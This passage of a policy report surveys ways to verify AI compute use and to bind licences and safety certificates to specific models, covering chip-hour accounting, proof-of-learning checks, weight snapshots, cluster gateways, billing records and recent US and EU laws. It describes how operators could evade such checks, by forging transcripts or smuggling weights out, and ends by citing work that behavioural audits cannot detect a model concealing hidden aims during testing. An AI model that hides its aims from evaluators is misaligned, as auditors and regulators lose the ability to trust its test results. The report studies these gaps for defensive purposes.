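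An allowance should state whether it covers model operations or hardware operations. A developer that used 10^25 model operations and 1.5 × 10^25 hardware operations would be exactly at an allowance of 10^25 if the authority counted model operations, and 50% over it if the authority counted hardware operations.

### One job declared twice

An operator can still hide forbidden work in the chip-hour table by reporting a real job twice. If the provider in the first example spent its 1.2 million unclaimed chip-hours on a forbidden run, it could fill the empty rows by declaring a genuine job of that size a second time, and no row would contain two claims.

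Baker and colleagues propose searching the declarations for duplicates and near-duplicates and requiring them to be rare. They reason that an honest operator would save the first result and reuse it. Comparing the hashes of whole jobs would find only exact copies, so a verifier could hash every document in the training data separately and investigate any two jobs that share, say, 98% of their documents.

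Some repetition is legitimate, because researchers may train the same model several times from different random starting points to check that a result was not luck. The agreement could therefore set a quota for repeated work, which would also limit how much an operator could hide this way. With a 2% quota, the provider with 10,000 chips could disguise at most 144,000 chip-hours a month.

An operator can also pad a real job without copying it. It might submit code containing calculations it never ran, or declare that it used a large model to produce answers that a smaller one could have predicted. Baker and colleagues would look for the unused calculations with automated code analysis, and would ask for the large model's intermediate results as well as its answers. They consider the unused calculations the harder problem.

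### Re-running part of a training run

Repeating every declared training run would take as much compute as the original runs. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method that needs less compute, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let companies prove they had trained a model. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at a particular moment. The verifier then follows four steps.

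1. It checks that the starting weights look random.
2. It selects several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. It loads the first checkpoint of each pair and trains the model on the data that the transcript lists for that segment.
4. It compares the result with the second checkpoint and accepts small differences.

Two runs of the same training steps rarely give identical results, even on the same type of chip. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 30 at random, it uses about 3% of the original compute. If a tenth of the segments are false, the verifier has a 96% chance of re-running at least one of them.

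Developers would not want to hand over their data and weights, so Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, and later brings the transcript itself to the cluster, which checks it against the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. The developer also has to store the checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

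*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same approach for whole data centres. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier re-runs some of the jobs in a mutually trusted data centre, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted data centre "a tall order" and expect most of the verification methods they survey to need years of research.

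Re-running segments does not expose a job declared twice, because a copy of a genuine transcript will pass every test. The verifier can close this gap by issuing a new random number for each declared run and requiring the developer to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from that number. Two runs with different numbers would then have different checkpoints throughout. To produce a second transcript, the developer would have to either repeat the training, which would use the chip-hours it wanted to hide, or forge the transcript.

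### Forged transcripts

Shavit reports that researchers have since forged transcripts that pass the checks of the original proof-of-learning method. That method was designed to stop outsiders from claiming somebody else's model. Shavit's task is harder, because a developer trying to hide a forbidden run has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run.

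In one attack, a developer joins records from different training runs and presents them as a single run. Each segment is genuine, so only the joins are false. If there is one join among 1,000 segments, re-running 30 at random has a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the size of the weight changes.

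Other forgers might choose the data or the starting weights to make training reach a result they have already picked. In 2023, Choi and colleagues addressed these attacks with a related method, proof-of-training-data, which aims to show which data produced a model. The verifier must be able to confirm that the starting weights and data order are random, since an attack that depends on a particular data order fails if someone else shuffles the data. The method also tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently, as models normally do. According to Baker and colleagues, experiments supported these defences, and in some of them the random variation between chips was small compared with the signs of cheating. They also describe the tests as limited and warn that new attacks could appear, because the defences rest on rules of thumb and not on a proof.

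The forger can also cheat in the code, by writing a program that appears to train a model but loads finished weights disguised as data. Baker and colleagues would require developers to submit training code in standard parts, with one that measures the model's error, one that calculates how to reduce it, and a short one that updates the weights. The verifier could replace the second part with its own version and check that the result was the same.

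Training that generates its own data is harder to check. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the developer cannot shuffle the data in advance or commit to them with a hash. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, but have no tested method for this.

Compute accounting makes transcripts harder to forge, because forgery also takes chip-hours. However, the accounting and the transcript checks depend on each other. The verifier needs genuine transcripts to know which chip-hours the declared jobs used, and needs to know that few chip-hours are unaccounted for to be confident that nobody had the compute for a forgery. The verifier should therefore have some evidence that depends on neither check, such as staff interviews or power readings.

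### Snapshots that tie a run to a chip

A transcript can show that a training run happened without showing which chips did it. Shavit proposes linking a run to its chips with weight snapshots, the fingerprints that inspectors looked for in the earlier estimate. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of it with millions or billions of weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy the piece to the server's storage and save a hash of it. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load a fake model just before each snapshot.

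An inspector who later reads the hash of a chip's snapshot can ask for the piece of the model that was hashed and the transcript of the run that produced it. Two different runs would practically never produce the same piece. If developers A and B both claim a chip for hour 350, and the chip saved a snapshot during that hour, at most one of them should have a genuine transcript that leads to it.

At Shavit's average rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, the 100 hours that A and B both claimed on 10,000 chips would produce about 4,200 snapshots. A double claim on a 72-chip rack for one day would produce about seven, and a double claim on one chip for one day would produce a snapshot only about 10% of the time, so the method suits large double claims.

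The design faces several obstacles. Different programs store weights in different parts of a chip's memory, so the software has to know where to look. Pausing one chip can hold up all the others in the run. Chips also do work that involves no model, such as climate simulations, and Shavit knows of no simple way to tell these jobs from training. Until somebody finds one, Shavit would leave some chips out of the scheme, so the verifier would have no snapshots from them.

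### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

A newer proposal, from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would leave the chips unchanged and put a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier can later pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. A separate secure facility then repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the same output.

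Suppose a gateway makes one hash for every 150 packets, and each packet contains one token, the short piece of text that a language model produces at each step. One answer is 120 tokens long and the next is 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. The operator has to know which answers each hash covers.

These hashes would make it harder to declare one job twice, because the operator would need two sets of outgoing data at two different times, and the verifier could check its list to see whether both had passed through the gateway. The evidence is weaker for training runs, which can go on for weeks while sending out little data. Cankaya and colleagues also say that their gateway prevents the results of secret work from leaving the building, but not the work itself.

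Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. A passive splitter on the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. Single hashed tokens would be as easy to guess as hashed serial numbers, because there are only about 200,000 possible tokens, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

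The costs are estimates, because no one has built the full device. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. At 200 bytes per token, which is an inefficient format, the data centre would send out 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing a year's data on 28-terabyte drives at €500 each would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate covers only the purchase of the drives, without spare copies or electricity. The verifier would also need to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Better packaging of the data could reduce both figures by several orders of magnitude.

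They have run the device only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single fast link at a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They say other teams have built similar filtering devices that work at 100 gigabits a second.

The gateway would also leak data. Language models' answers vary slightly from run to run, so an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token without failing the check. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues hope to reduce the leak by making models' calculations exactly repeatable.

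### Billing records and runs split between providers

Cloud providers already keep much of the information that the chip-hour table needs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that providers record which hardware each customer rented and for how long, because they bill for it in units of time ranging from seconds to months. Customers would find these records difficult or impossible to alter. If customer A declares 4.0 million chip-hours and the provider's bills show 3.0 million, the difference of 1.0 million has to be explained.

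Bills do not always show who used a chip. A customer may reserve chips for a month and leave them idle for a week, and the provider may rent them to someone else during that week. Both bills would be genuine and would include the same chip-hours. The table should therefore record reserved hours separately from used hours and apply the one-hour limit only to used hours.

Heim and colleagues describe two ways a provider could estimate a customer's computation. The theoretical budget uses only billing data, multiplying the rented chips' top speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. Without the allowance for utilisation, it gives an upper limit on what the customer could have done. The empirical budget uses measurements such as the chips' operation counters, power use or data traffic. Providers can make this estimate more precise, but it is still an upper limit for any particular training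 run, because some of the operations may belong to other jobs.

A provider can also try to recognise the type of job from such measurements. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves under uniform conditions, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. Classifiers would be more useful for flagging jobs to check more closely, for example when hours declared as a weather simulation look like training.

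A developer can keep each provider's records below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run between providers. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer trains one model for 30 days at each of three providers in turn, each provider records only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. Each provider in this example would record about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second, the same rate as a 90-day run that reaches the threshold, and could report the customer on that basis.

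A developer could avoid this test by using ten small clusters at once, so that each had a low rate. Heim and colleagues compare this tactic to splitting a large bank payment into smaller ones to avoid a report. The clusters would have to exchange data during the run, though, and providers already measure the traffic in and out. A regulator could also add up all the providers' records under the customer's verified identity. Providers that do not want to show each other their customer lists could use the private comparison methods described earlier.

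Billing records are a much weaker check when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as several of the largest are. An internal bill proves little because the same management controls both sides. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover these companies' internal use, and a verifier would need measurements from outside the company to check that use.

### Compute that counts towards two models

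All the checks so far concern the use of chip-hours, and each chip-hour can be used only once. Attributing compute to a particular model follows a different rule. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 0.9 × 10^25 operations and then makes two versions, each with a further 0.2 × 10^25. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as potentially posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

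| Model | Compute used (× 10^25 operations) | Compute behind the model (× 10^25 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Version 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Version 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The chips did 1.3 × 10^25 operations in total. Both versions still exceed the threshold, because each benefits from all the base model's training. If the developer could split the base model's compute between them, each would have only 0.65 × 10^25 operations and both would fall below the threshold. Counting the base model in full towards both is correct, because a safety threshold concerns what each model can do.

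Allowances are different because a cap limits how much computation chips perform. The developer should therefore surrender allowances for 1.3 × 10^25 operations, counting the base model's compute once.

Policy groups disagree about what other compute to count toward a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything the developer used to produce the final system, including compute for data preparation, recomputation and abandoned branches. They compare this with guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a June 2025 draft by the European Commission. They say that leaving out recomputation and abandoned branches, as earlier guidance had recommended, would let developers conceal large parts of their work. The Commission has since published guidelines, so its rules may differ from the draft.

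The biggest disagreement is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues and the Commission's draft would count the teacher's training compute, while the Forum's guidance would not. Casper and colleagues give an example of what this omits. The Chinese company DeepSeek is widely said to have spent $6 million on its V3 model, but they say it made V3 partly by distilling its R1 model, whose training the figure does not include.

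In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower starting point. They would count all computation that directly contributed to changes in the released model's weights, and would allow exclusions only under clear criteria. This definition would probably leave out an abandoned experiment, which Casper and colleagues would include. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

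A model's total can count the same compute twice when it includes the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to turn it into a teacher. It then trains a student from the same base model on the teacher's output, using another 1 × 10^25 operations. Adding the base model, the student's training and the teacher's full 8 × 10^25 gives 15 × 10^25, which counts the base model twice. The correct total is 9 × 10^25. Itemised logs like those of the guarantee processors would prevent this mistake.

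Casper and colleagues would exempt models and data that a developer obtained free from public sources, partly because the records behind them are often poor. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, they suggest that regulators count anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.

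An exemption should apply only to attribution. If a developer left 200,000 chip-hours of exempt safety work out of its chip-hour declarations, the verifier would find a gap that looked the same as a hidden run. The developer should declare those hours like any others and mark them as exempt. It could do this in the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose, which includes a description, a calculation and a justification for each activity.

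A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how many operations they took. Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the figure from the market price of compute. The seller would declare the chip-hours as its own use, and the buyer would add the estimated operations to the total for its own model. A regulator adding up the industry's total use would count only the seller's figure.

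Casper and colleagues leave open how to treat several models that share a base, and suggest that regulators might apply their rules to a developer or a family of models. Under such a rule, the two versions in the table would be one case with 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The developer would avoid repeating similar tests, but the regulator would have to decide how much a version could change before it needed its own tests.

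## Tying a licence or safety certificate to one model and one developer

A developer that reports its chip-hours accurately can still cite one training licence for two runs, or show customers a certificate that an auditor signed for a different model. To prevent this, the licence or certificate has to contain something that only the right run, model or developer can match.

### Registering a run before it starts

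Suppose developer A holds licence 5, which covers one run of up to 10^26 operations. A and the authority could tie the licence to that run in five steps.

1. The authority sends A a random number for licence 5.
2. A hashes that number together with its own name. The result is the run's seed, a short number from which a public formula generates all the model's random starting weights.
3. A writes down the settings, such as the model's size and the number of training steps, and a data plan, which lists the hash of every batch of data in the order the model will receive it.
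4. A hashes the seed, the settings, the data plan and a secret random string together. The registry records the result next to licence 5 and marks the licence as used.
5. Each chip's built-in software logs the same hash when training begins.

Shavit proposes the public formula, the advance commitment and the log entry on the chip, and the other steps adapt these ideas to licences. The secret string stops the registry, or a rival, from testing guesses about A's plan against the hash.

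A false plan is hard to build because, when A registers, it does not know which weights the chips' random snapshots will capture. It therefore cannot work backwards from those weights to a plan that looks harmless. A also does not know which tests the verifier will run later. Shavit suggests that verifiers collect secret tests, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency also does not disclose all its methods.

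Developer A might use licence 5 for run 17 and again for run 18. If run 18 follows the registered plan, it produces nearly the same model as run 17, and A has wasted the compute. If run 18 uses other data or settings, its transcript will not match the registered hash. If developer B gets a copy of the licence, B's name produces a different seed, and the registry already shows the licence as used.

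### One long run reported as several short ones

A developer that wants a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could obtain licences 5, 6 and 7, each for 10^26, and start the second and third runs from the final weights of the run before. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a public formula generates from a short seed. The verifier runs the formula for licence 6, which takes very little compute, and compares the result with the run's first checkpoint. If the developer started that run from the final weights of the run under licence 5, the two will not match. If it starts all three runs from the generated weights, it gets three models of 10^26 operations each instead of one of 3 × 10^26.

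Under the data plan, a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy is still the same run, as long as it continues through the registered list of data from where it stopped.

Developers often have good reasons to build on a finished model. When they do, the registry could accept the parent model's hash in place of a seed and add the parent's operations to the run's total. A's run under licence 6 would then total 2 × 10^26 operations and fail immediately.

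The seed test does not catch a developer that uses one model to teach another. A could train a teacher under licence 5, then start a student from random weights under licence 6 and train it on the teacher's answers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators assume that reusing a model this way can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A student trained with 10^26 operations might then be as capable as a model trained with 10^27 without a teacher. The registry could require the data plan to name any model that wrote part of the data, although A could leave the teacher out and describe its answers as ordinary text.

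### Runs that cannot follow a fixed plan

Training plans change as engineers lower a setting when training becomes unstable or drop a batch of faulty data. Shavit's formal definition allows for this by counting a transcript as false only if it differs from the true one by more than a set number of data points or a set distance in the settings. A licence would need similar tolerances. With a tolerance of 1% of the data, for example, A could replace one batch in a hundred without asking, but would have to register larger changes before they took effect. The seed and the limit on operations should stay fixed, because otherwise A could amend its plan until it described a different run.

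Reinforcement learning fits this scheme poorly, because A cannot hash the model's attempts at a task before the model makes them. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the commitment to this case. A could still register the tasks, the program that scores the attempts and the number of attempts, and then log a hash of each batch of attempts before the model learns from it. A could not then change the record afterwards, but could still choose attempts to suit an undeclared purpose. Reinforcement learning also usually starts from a finished model, so the registry would have to rely on that model's hash instead of a seed.

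No authority runs such a register. Shavit suggests that companies could begin by voluntarily publishing hashed transcripts of their large training runs. This would show that the method works, but it would not prove that they had trained nothing else.

### What an auditor signs

A certificate that identifies a model only by name can be reused for any other model the developer gives that name. The auditor prevents this by including a hash of the model's files, which no altered copy will match.

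Software companies already use signed statements of this kind. The in-toto framework produces a signed record of each step in building a program, including the hashes of the files involved. Tan and colleagues use in-toto records, signed with Sigstore, for claims about AI models, and list what the records should contain. The training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, type of chip, and the run's start and end times. The release claims include the file format, any program code packed in with the weights, the results of security scans, and a summary of evaluations, the item closest to a safety certificate.

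In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public website. The model's file format allows hidden code to run when the file opens. The team's software quarantines the model and records what is missing.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that trains a model on a user's behalf, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting record itself. On one machine with a consumer graphics card, producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job, which added about 3% to a 13-second training run and less than 0.2% to a 231-second run.

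These were small models, and larger files take longer to hash. At one gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes, which is still negligible compared with weeks of training. The restrictions on users are a bigger drawback. Vandendriessche and colleagues' platform does not let users run their own code, because they might use it to falsify the record, and it supports only a few standard types of training. A frontier developer would not accept these restrictions. Users also have to trust whoever holds the platform's single signing key.

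Anyone can copy a file along with its certificate, so binding the certificate to one developer takes a further step. The auditor can include the developer's public key in the signed text, which lets a customer challenge the developer the way a verifier challenges a chip. A company that had only copied the certificate could not sign the reply.

Hashes are most useful to customers who receive the weights. Most customers of the largest models send requests to the developer's servers and never receive a file to hash, so they have to rely on an inspector or on chips that sign a statement identifying the model they are running.

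### Changes after the certificate

A matching hash proves that the files are identical, which is stricter than some purposes need and too loose for others.

| Change | Does the hash of the weights change? | Should the certificate still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer compresses the model | Yes | Only after the auditor repeats the tests that compression could affect |
| Somebody fine-tunes the model | Yes | No, until somebody tests the new version |
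| The developer changes the safeguards around the model | No | Only for claims about the weights alone |
| A developer distils a new model from the certified one | Yes | No |
| Another company buys the developer | No | For claims about the model, but not for claims about the developer |

Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The compressed copy behaves much like the original, but not identically, and has a different hash. Since compression takes little compute, an auditor with access to the original could repeat it, check that the result's hash matches the compressed copy's, run a shorter set of tests and sign for both versions. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have classed such a copy as a "derivative" of the original. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the term covered unmodified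 copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software.

Rules on fine-tuning mostly use compute to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified version, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a base model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25. Senate Bill 1047 set its threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards a model's total compute once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 operations for the same base model. They chose 15% because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant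 improvement in general performance, about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the original compute. A company that fine-tuned this base model with 2 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed only Pistillo and Villalobos's threshold.

The Commission's test for who is responsible for a model would be a poor guide to whether a certificate still applies. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of fine-tuned models, one of them trained further on mathematics, and in every case the fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute. They find that fine-tuning can greatly affect performance on narrow tasks even where general ability stays much the same, and a safety test may concern such a task. It would be safer to suspend the certificate whenever the model's hash changes, until somebody repeats the tests. The drawback is that a developer that updates its model every week would need a new certificate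 every week. It could run short tests on every version and the full set every few months.

If a regulator looked at each modification separately, a company could also fine-tune a model three times, using 30% of the original compute each time, and stay below the one-third threshold. Linking each version's record to its parent's would expose this. Vandendriessche and colleagues list such a chain of records as future work.

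The opposite problem arises when the safeguards change but the weights do not. Developers surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests and with standing instructions on how to answer. A developer could remove the filters the day after the audit, and the hash of the weights would stay the same. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tie a certificate to the whole product. The scheme signs the data, training code, settings, weights and the code that runs the model separately, then links them in a record of the deployed system. A certificate for that record would fail if the developer swapped any linked part.

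A model can become more capable even when its weights and filters stay the same, if it uses more compute on each answer. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual per answer can make up for about 100 times less compute in training. An auditor who tests a model with one minute of computing per answer learns little about what it does with ten hours, so the certificate should state how much compute the tests allowed.

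A distilled model has its own weights, and its teacher's certificate does not show what the student learned. The student may have learned the teacher's chemistry skills but not to refuse dangerous requests. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the EU's AI Act does not make clear whether reusing a model counts towards the Act's compute threshold when the teacher was itself below that threshold. Wasi and colleagues would require a distilled model's file to link to its teacher's, but only so that readers can trace the energy used to train the teacher. An auditor could use the same link to see which of the teacher's known faults to look for in the student.

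If company B buys developer A, a certificate that the model failed to help with a given task remains true because the weights haven't changed. A certificate that A guards its weights well or reports accidents promptly may no longer hold, because B may replace A's staff and procedures. The auditor should reissue the first kind with B's key and examine B before issuing the second. If A instead sells B a copy of the weights and keeps its own, both companies hold files with the same hash, and only the key in the certificate shows which company the auditor examined. EU law deals with part of this problem by making a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market legally responsible as its provider.

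### Expiry, withdrawal and stored copies

An expiry date is the simplest protection against old certificates, because it is part of the signed text and anyone can check it offline. The EU's AI Act allows certificates for high-risk systems to last up to five years when the AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and up to four years for other listed uses. Large developers release new models several times a year, so four years is a very long time for a certificate that covers one model.

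Auditors sometimes need to withdraw a certificate early, for instance after finding a fault in a test, but they cannot recall the copies that customers have stored. Instead, the auditor can publish a status list, a signed and dated string with one bit for each certificate, where 0 means valid and 1 means withdrawn. To check certificate 4,217, a customer downloads the list and looks at position 4,217. A list for 100,000 certificates is 12.5 kilobytes, so customers can download all of it and the auditor does not learn which certificate they are checking.

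A customer that checks only its stored copy of a certificate will never notice a withdrawal, and one that stores the status list will not notice until it next downloads the list. For example, if its software downloads the list on 1 March and keeps it for a week, and the auditor withdraws certificate 4,217 on 3 March, the software will accept the certificate until 8 March. If the software also accepts certificates whenever it cannot reach the list, a dishonest developer could prolong the delay by blocking the download.

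The auditor can prevent this by printing a "next update" date on each list and telling customers to reject any certificate once that date has passed without a new list. However, a fault at the auditor could then halt every customer at once. A company about to deploy a new model can wait for the list, but a hospital already using one may need a few days' grace, because switching the system off could do more harm than an out-of-date certificate.

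### What the laws record in late 2026

Five laws create some kind of record of AI developers, auditors or products, but none requires a certificate to contain a model's hash.

| Law | What goes on record | Who can look it up | Would a reused certificate stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems and their providers, with the number and expiry date of any certificate | The public, except for some police and migration uses | Perhaps, if one certificate number appeared under two systems |
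| California SB 813 | Organisations that the state designates to assess AI risks | The public can read the criteria; the organisations report yearly to the state | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors, each with a registration number | The public | No, but a customer could trace the auditor and ask |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statements from large developers, and audit results | The state receives the statements; developers must publish audit results | A false or outdated claim about the developer might, but not one about a model |
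| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure statements from large developers | The state receives them | No |

The EU's database comes closest to a registry of certificates, although the duties for high-risk systems had not started to apply in late 2026. It would hold few certificates, because for most of the listed uses, such as software that screens job applicants, providers assess their own systems and no outside body issues a certificate. General-purpose models have no certificates under the Act. A provider that substantially changes a high-risk system needs a new assessment, unless it described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it.

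California passed its two laws together in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Hiring one is voluntary. A developer may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

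The law also directs the agency to avoid duplicated work by accepting audits that organisations prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Showing one audit to two authorities is then lawful, much like reporting one training run to two governments. But an authority that accepts such an audit needs a way to tell which version of the model it covered, and the law does not require one. The agency must also write procedures for ending an organisation's designation, but the law does not specify whether the assessments that organisation has already signed would remain valid.

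The companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling audits that the law covers. Each auditor gets a unique number and must give the client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The public can report misconduct, which can lead to removal from the registry. A customer who doubts an audit could therefore check that the auditor exists and ask whether the signature is genuine, but could not look up which models the auditor had examined, because the registry lists auditors and not audits. Requiring the signed statement to include the model's hash, and publishing the statements, would close most of that gap at little cost. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who calls 2027 "the year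 of the AI audit" and expects more audit rules to follow.

Illinois's law is compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that audits begin a year later. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law, and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the results must be published. A developer could not easily present last year's audit as this year's, because anyone could compare the two. But an auditor may not look at a model released in February until the following January, and until then the developer can truthfully say that it passed its last audit.

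The law covers part of that gap by requiring a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises. The developer produces the report itself and need not publish one if it decides its changes are not substantial, so the definition of "substantial" matters as much here as it does for certificates.

New York and Illinois both require large developers to file disclosure statements with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These statements identify the company, so they can help a regulator find out who is responsible for a model after a merger, but they cannot show whether a certificate belongs to that model.

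### A genuine certificate for a weak test

Binding a certificate perfectly to one model and one developer does not help if the test behind it was too easy or looked for the wrong thing. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this is already normal for the most serious safety claims. Auditors mostly test models by asking questions and observing the answers. This can reveal a dangerous ability or measure bias, but it cannot rule out hidden aims, because a model that conceals them during the test gives the same answers as a model that has none.

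Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, recommendations and voluntary frameworks, and concentrated on seven. None of the seven consistently limited the claims it called for to those that independent testers have enough access to check. As better evidence, Seth and Sankarapu point to a study in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those detectors need access to the model's weights and activity, which outside auditors rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu accept that reading a model's internals is not yet reliable enough to settle such claims alone.

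Binding ties a certificate's claim to a specific model and developer. Without it, even a better test would not help, since a developer could pass it with one model and sell another. The objection is still correct about what a certificate proves, and a signature may make a weak test look more impressive than it is.

Binding also makes it easier to deal with weak tests. If each certificate names the test and its version, and researchers later discover that models can cheat on version 2, the auditor can find every certificate that relied on that version and withdraw them all in the next status list. Customers would then know which models need testing again.
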